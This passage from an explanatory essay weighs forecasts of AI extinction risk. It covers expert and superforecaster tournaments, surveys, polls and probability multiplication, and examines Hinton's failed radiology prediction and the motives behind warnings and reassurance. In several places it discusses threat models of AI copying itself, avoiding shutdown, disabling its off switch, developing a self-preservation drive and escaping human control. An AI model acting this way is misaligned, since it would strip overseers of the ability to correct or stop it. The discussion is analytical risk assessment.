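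The two groups then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one point on average. Part of the dispute is about timing, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Over that period, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance.

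The tournament makes it harder to dismiss either group's estimate as uninformed. The AI specialists knew more about AI, and the superforecasters had better forecasting records, but those records came from questions that resolve within months or a few years. Skill at predicting an election may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented event several decades away.

### Whether familiarity explains concern

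Severin Field examined whether the disagreement comes from differences in what experts have read. He surveyed 111 people, about two thirds of them academics, and asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as a future agent that people might be unable to control.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for the subgoal argument. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who were less familiar with such ideas tended to worry less. Another of the ideas was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew about it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared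 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. He may be right, but his data fit other explanations equally well. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. He also recruited most of his safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, through a fellowship in their field, so they knew its vocabulary. The link is weak too, since the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

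His survey included a small experiment that counts against the explanation. Each participant read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology by a well-known writer, and their views barely changed. A single passage is much less than a whole literature, but the effect might have been larger if ignorance were the main obstacle. The most worried participants were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse Field's argument and say that they worry because they don't know how AI is built.

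The experts agreed more than the two clusters suggest. Overall, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. At least some of them must have accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing its name. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

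### What the public believes

Fear of AI is widespread, but pollsters rarely ask for a probability. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

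"Moderate risk" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, so these answers aren't directly comparable to Hinton's estimate or the AI Impacts median. People may also disagree about whether "destroy humanity" requires everyone to die.

The news of that week can't be the only reason for the result. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, long before the attack on Hugging Face, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The two polls used different questions, so the ten-point difference doesn't show that fear had grown. Most people have no special knowledge of the subject, so their answers are evidence of what voters might support, not of how large the danger is. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

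### Multiplying the steps

Some people try to improve on gut feeling by splitting the path to extinction into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The five claims behind the warning have a combined probability of about 33% if each has an 80% chance, but only about 3% (0.5⁵) if each has a 50% chance. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. In practice, people easily get these probabilities wrong, which can make the result too low or too high.

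Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low a result if people estimate each step separately and ignore what the steps have in common. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be very hard or very easy to control. If it is hard, each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the actual chance of all five is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, or about 30%, roughly ten times as high.

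A long list of steps can also make almost anything look improbable. To get to work, a commuter has to wake up, find her keys and catch a bus, among other things. If she cautiously gives each of ten such steps a 90% chance, her estimate implies that she will arrive on only about 35% of days, though she actually arrives on nearly all of them. Most people are reluctant to give a probability as high as 99.5%, so they underestimate each step slightly, and the errors compound.

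Disaster may not require every step, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that some steps can happen together, that events can start partway through the sequence, and that people could lose power through growing dependence without any single decisive incident. Each additional route raises the total probability. Three independent routes, each with a 3% chance, give a combined chance of almost 9%.

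Leaving out a necessary step makes the result too high. According to the same paper, an argument for extinction must include reasons why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. If someone multiplies five steps at 80% each, she gets 33%. If she then adds a step she had forgotten, that the AI could keep running without people, and gives it a 30% chance, her total falls to about 10%.

An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. The last of the five claims is that nobody will stop AI in time. A reader might give it 80% because governments do so little now. But by then AI would already have overtaken people at most work and shown signs of hostile aims, and frightened governments might do much more. If she lowers the last step to 40% for this reason, the total drops to 16%.

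The result also depends on which outcome a person divides into steps. Someone could list five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, such as solving alignment and preventing a race between countries. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of disaster is 67%. The earlier method put disaster at 33% with the same five inputs. Multiplying the steps is most useful for finding out which step two people disagree about, but it can't make the final number more reliable than the guesses behind it.

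### Acting on a number without a track record

People can trust a weather forecaster's "30% chance of rain" if it has rained on about three in ten of the days when she gave that forecast. Nobody can build such a record for human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts also have no record of forecasting the arrival of AGI. We therefore cannot check whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

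AI Impacts argues, however, that governments already rely on guesses about the future, whether stated or not, whenever they decide to speed up or regulate a technology, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. The group also sees its survey results as a correction to the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys do disprove that claim, however inexact the 5% or 10% figures may be.

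A rough estimate of the risk can be enough to justify spending on safety, provided that the money does some good, but not to settle how much to spend. Under Jones's condition for such spending, with the low effectiveness used earlier, a country that puts the risk at 10% should spend about 15% of GDP on reducing it, and one that puts it at 0.5% should spend about 0.9%. For the United States, 0.9% of GDP is well over $200 billion a year.

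Deciding whether to build a dangerous AI at all requires a more precise number. In the earlier example of a single gamble that makes everyone ten times as rich, people with γ = 2 should accept a risk of extinction of up to about 13%. If Hinton's 10 to 20% is taken as the chance of extinction, they should take the gamble at the lower end of his range but not at the upper end. They should also reject it at his private figure of more than 50% and accept it at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

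## How far the warners and the economists can be trusted

Since nobody can check the estimates of extinction risk, many people judge the warning by who gives it. Hinton's Nobel prize persuades some of them, while his old forecast about radiologists makes others doubt him. Anyone, whether Hinton or an economist, deserves more trust if they know the subject, their earlier forecasts came true and they gain nothing from being believed.

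### What each side knows

Philip Ball writes in Prospect that the public treated Hawking's prophecies with "guru-like gravitas". Hawking earned that standing through his work in physics, which gave him no special insight into software. He partly compensated by writing with Stuart Russell and borrowing from I. J. Good. Since readers can consult both directly, Hawking's support brings the argument publicity but adds little evidence for it.

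Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he had worked on neural networks since arriving there as a graduate student in 1972. Few people know more about how these systems learn. That knowledge helps him judge whether AI will overtake people and, to some extent, whether training could give it aims that nobody chose. But he has no special training in economics, institutions or weapons, so he is no better able than other well-read people to say whether an AI could defeat an army or whether governments would step in.

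Economists have roughly the opposite strengths. They know how firms adopt machines and what happens to jobs and wages afterwards, but not what an AI model will be able to do in 2030.

No profession covers all five claims behind the warning, so anyone who estimates the probability that all five are true, even at near zero, is speaking partly outside their field.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

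At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, then added that "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Joshua Gans, the economist who later wrote about the AI that fears its own successor, was in the audience. He remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

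The ten years have now passed, and the United States has more radiologists than before. The first row of the table, from Imaging Technology News (2024), counts radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The other rows come from a Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
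|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | +17% |
| All practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) | +4% |
| Training positions | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) | +33% |

Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and hospitals struggle to fill posts. AI is not the only reason. The American College of Radiology, which represents the profession, reports that the share of radiologists who leave each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

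Some articles also cite growth of 26%. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* gives this figure as a projection for the 32 years from 2023, or about 0.7% a year. As a projection, it can't show that Hinton's forecast failed.

Training a radiologist takes about five years, and American hospitals take on very roughly 1,200 trainees a year. If they had followed his advice and taken none after 2016, the country would now be short of another 6,000 radiologists, about 15% of the total. The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

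In a June 2026 podcast, transcribed in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton explained why he had been wrong about radiologists. He said he hadn't foreseen that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans.

Most radiologists do much more than interpret images, which took only 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals cited in Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. If AI halved that time and changed nothing else, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time, so the same staff could handle about 22% more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up the saving.

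Mousa describes other obstacles too. An AI tool can be as much as 20 percentage points less accurate on scans from a hospital where it wasn't trained. Insurers are reluctant to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

Hinton's narrower claim, that AI would become better at reading images, has held up in part. In 2017 one model detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By February 2026, 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices with American approval were for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). But most of these models detect only one condition in one kind of image. A radiologist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology* says that even a model that is more reliable on average makes some mistakes a person would not. The head of New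 York's public hospitals nevertheless thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this.

Hinton has become more critical of his forecast. In 2025 he said that he had meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He was too generous to himself, because advice to stop training radiologists concerns the whole job. In June 2026 he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but said he didn't know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer. He also still sets short deadlines. According to heise online's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said at a trade fair in Berlin that AI would be able to replace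 radiologists "in about five years", while the doctors did other things.

### What the radiology mistake shows

Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a conservative commentary, uses the mistake to argue against regulating AI. It argues that if Hinton could be so wrong about a field close to his own, politicians who know less should not write strict rules. But Hinton was wrong mostly about hospitals, patients and doctors' daily work, which he had never studied. His mistake is a good reason to discount what he says about employment, but a weaker reason to doubt what he says about how neural networks learn. On employment, he told Senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025 that "massive unemployment" from AI seemed very likely to many people (Fore, *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, 2026).

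Hinton once assumed that a capable machine would quickly displace the people around it. This affects his warning about extinction, because parts of that warning concern institutions, and he may be making the same assumption when he gives dates for a takeover. In the conversation with Sanders, he acknowledged the difficulty of forecasting AI, comparing it to driving in fog, with a clear view for a year or two and "no idea" about ten years ahead. That uncertainty fits his refusal to rule out disaster, but it makes any figure for the next ten years hard to defend, including the 1% that he called very foolish.

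Gans draws a more hopeful lesson from radiology, which he treats as the canary in the coal mine. It looked like the job most exposed to AI, and it is thriving, which he takes as a sign that other jobs may be safe too. This is good evidence about the AI of the past ten years. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to something like AGI, but the extinction argument is about what happens after such a leap.

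Some of the damage may also show up late in employment figures. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, who work on job training in California, suspect in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026) that AI is taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from.

Hinton has had one very large success in his own field. He backed neural networks for decades before they worked well. When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, most AI researchers were trying to make machines reason with symbols and rules, and few worked on neural networks. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, an excerpt from his book, Wright (2026) doubts that even Hinton foresaw what they would become. Until 2023 Hinton also believed that machines cleverer than people were a long way off. He now thinks he underestimated how fast AI would improve, although he had expected it to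 change a profession too soon.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

AI researchers used to expect too much. Some of the field's founders, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, believed machines would match human thought within a couple of decades. Ball points out that no computer beat the world chess champion until 1997, and that the one that did could only play chess.

More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the questions that had since been settled from its 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters had disagreed about extinction. Three were about how well AI would do on standard tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that occurred.

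| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Unlikely things do happen, so one low probability proves little. These three results also aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. Still, both groups erred in the same direction, and the specialists gave the actual results two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Skill at forecasting elections and wars did not carry over fully to AI. That weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction to the specialists' 3%, though predicting exam scores is very different from predicting human survival.

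The institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked the experts how AI would score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about four years ahead of that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The test's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower.

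The panel's results also need some care. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a critic found an error in how it had framed a question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Not every forecast has been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two tests, one of AI research and one of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had assumed that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. The error is worrying because hacking is one of the abilities that would matter most in a conflict with AI.

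Economists have no obvious advantage in forecasting AI's progress. Those in Karger's survey gave almost the same probabilities as the AI specialists, so if the specialists were too cautious, the economists probably were too. Acemoglu has already had to revise his view of what the models can do. Economists did better on radiology, which Hinton got wrong. Gans and his co-authors discussed the radiology forecast in their book *Prediction Machines*. Unlike Hinton, they checked what radiologists do all day, and they listed five tasks that people would keep, at least for some time, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked.

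In recent years, AI has tended to pass tests sooner than forecasters expected and to replace workers later than Hinton expected. It is reasonable to trust AI specialists more on what AI will be able to do, and economists more on how soon it will replace workers. Neither record helps much in judging whether a very capable system would have aims that conflict with ours, because events have not yet clearly settled any forecast on that subject.

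### Who gains from talk of doom

Ball argues that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. He says technology companies have spread a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the claim that AI could kill everyone adds to this myth by implying that only a genius could make something so dangerous. The linguist Emily Bender objects that news reports treat insiders as experts whether they are excited or frightened, but ignore outside critics or label them "sceptics". Paris Marx, who presents a podcast critical of the technology industry, says that the industry's sensational warnings deserve caution and doubts that it is a trustworthy source.

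A company could profit from such warnings in several ways. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which could attract buyers. Strict safety rules may suit large firms better than small ones, because large firms can afford the lawyers and the tests. Writing about extinction in 2035 could also keep journalists from covering the present harms that Ball lists, such as the copying of authors' work and the electricity that data centres use.

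The advertising theory is weak because customers want powerful software that also does as they ask, and a warning that nobody can control AI makes it look powerful but unlikely to obey them. Hinton describes a simpler business plan. He told Sanders that the companies are spending roughly a trillion dollars on data centres and chips, and expect to earn much of it back by selling AI that does people's jobs more cheaply. For that plan to work, buyers have to believe that AI can do those jobs, but they don't have to fear that it will kill them.

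The point about large firms is stronger, but rules that favour large firms may still be needed. Expensive drug trials favour big pharmaceutical companies, and most people still want drugs tested before they take them.

Commercial interest also can't explain where the warning came from. Turing and Good described machines that might escape human control in the 1950s and 1960s, when there was no AI industry to advertise. Nor does it explain everyone who repeats the warning today. Coxon gave up his unvested shares. Bengio has stayed at a university, and TRT World noted in 2023 that he was the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, who had not taken a job with a technology giant. (Hinton and LeCun were the others.)

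A personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone believes what he says, but not that he is right, since people have given up careers for mistaken beliefs. Warners outside the companies have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and organisations that campaign against the danger raise money by describing it.

The evidence about Hinton's motives is mixed. He left Google to speak freely, but he was 75 and retiring, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. In May 2023 he held shares in Cohere, an AI company, and said he would keep them because language models were useful in medicine and elsewhere. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, complained at the time of fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Strict regulation prompted by Hinton's warnings would probably have hurt his investment, so it gave him no reason to exaggerate.

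### Margaret Mitchell's criticism of Hinton

Margaret Mitchell, who once helped to lead Google's AI ethics team (and is not the Melanie Mitchell quoted earlier), complained in 2023 that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google. In 2020 Google had forced out Timnit Gebru, a researcher who studied the harms of large language models, and it later forced out Mitchell too. Mitchell called it a privilege that Hinton could pass over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off".

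Hinton's change of mind in 2023 explains why he had not warned about extinction before, but not why he was silent about Gebru or about harms that Google's own staff had documented. Mitchell's criticism of his priorities is fair, and it makes his resignation look less brave. But his record on these issues doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cause human extinction.

### Who gains from reassurance

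People who dismiss the danger also have commercial interests. Huang, who put the risk at zero, sells the chips that AI runs on, and Gomez sells language models. LeCun's company is trying a rival method, so he gains if investors conclude that language models are a dead end. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial interests should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

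Radiology has become part of the industry's publicity. Technology executives mentioned it several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to GRASP Lab. Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, called it a "bright future that the tech industry can point to". Companies can therefore use both a frightening story about AI and a comforting one, so we can't tell from their interests which story is true.

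Most academic economists earn nothing from either story, though some now work for AI companies, as Korinek and the staff of the Anthropic Institute do. Their career interests are less visible. If Growiec is right about reviewers and editors, a young economist who wants a permanent post does better to publish on productivity than on extinction, which partly explains why economists have said relatively little about extinction.

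### When the speaker matters

A speaker's expertise, record and motives matter most when listeners have to take his word for something. They have to take Hinton's word for his 10% figure because he offers no calculation behind it, and his radiology forecast is a good reason for caution. They also have to trust what AI companies report about their unreleased models, because outsiders can't repeat the measurements. It is therefore sensible to ask what a company gains from a result and whether anyone independent has checked it.

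Readers can check the subgoal argument without trusting the person who makes it, by working through the example of an agent that gains by disabling its off switch. They can check the economists' formulas in the same way. Jones's rule for when to switch off a dangerous AI follows from his assumptions, so a critic has to show which assumption is wrong.

Ball complains that people assume the builders of a technology must know best, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how that assumption can fail. Bender proposes consulting "many different kinds of expertise". She wants this mainly to limit the power of technology companies, but it would also help with the question of extinction. The engineers who run a power grid, for instance, would know better than Hinton or Acemoglu how long it would keep working without people.
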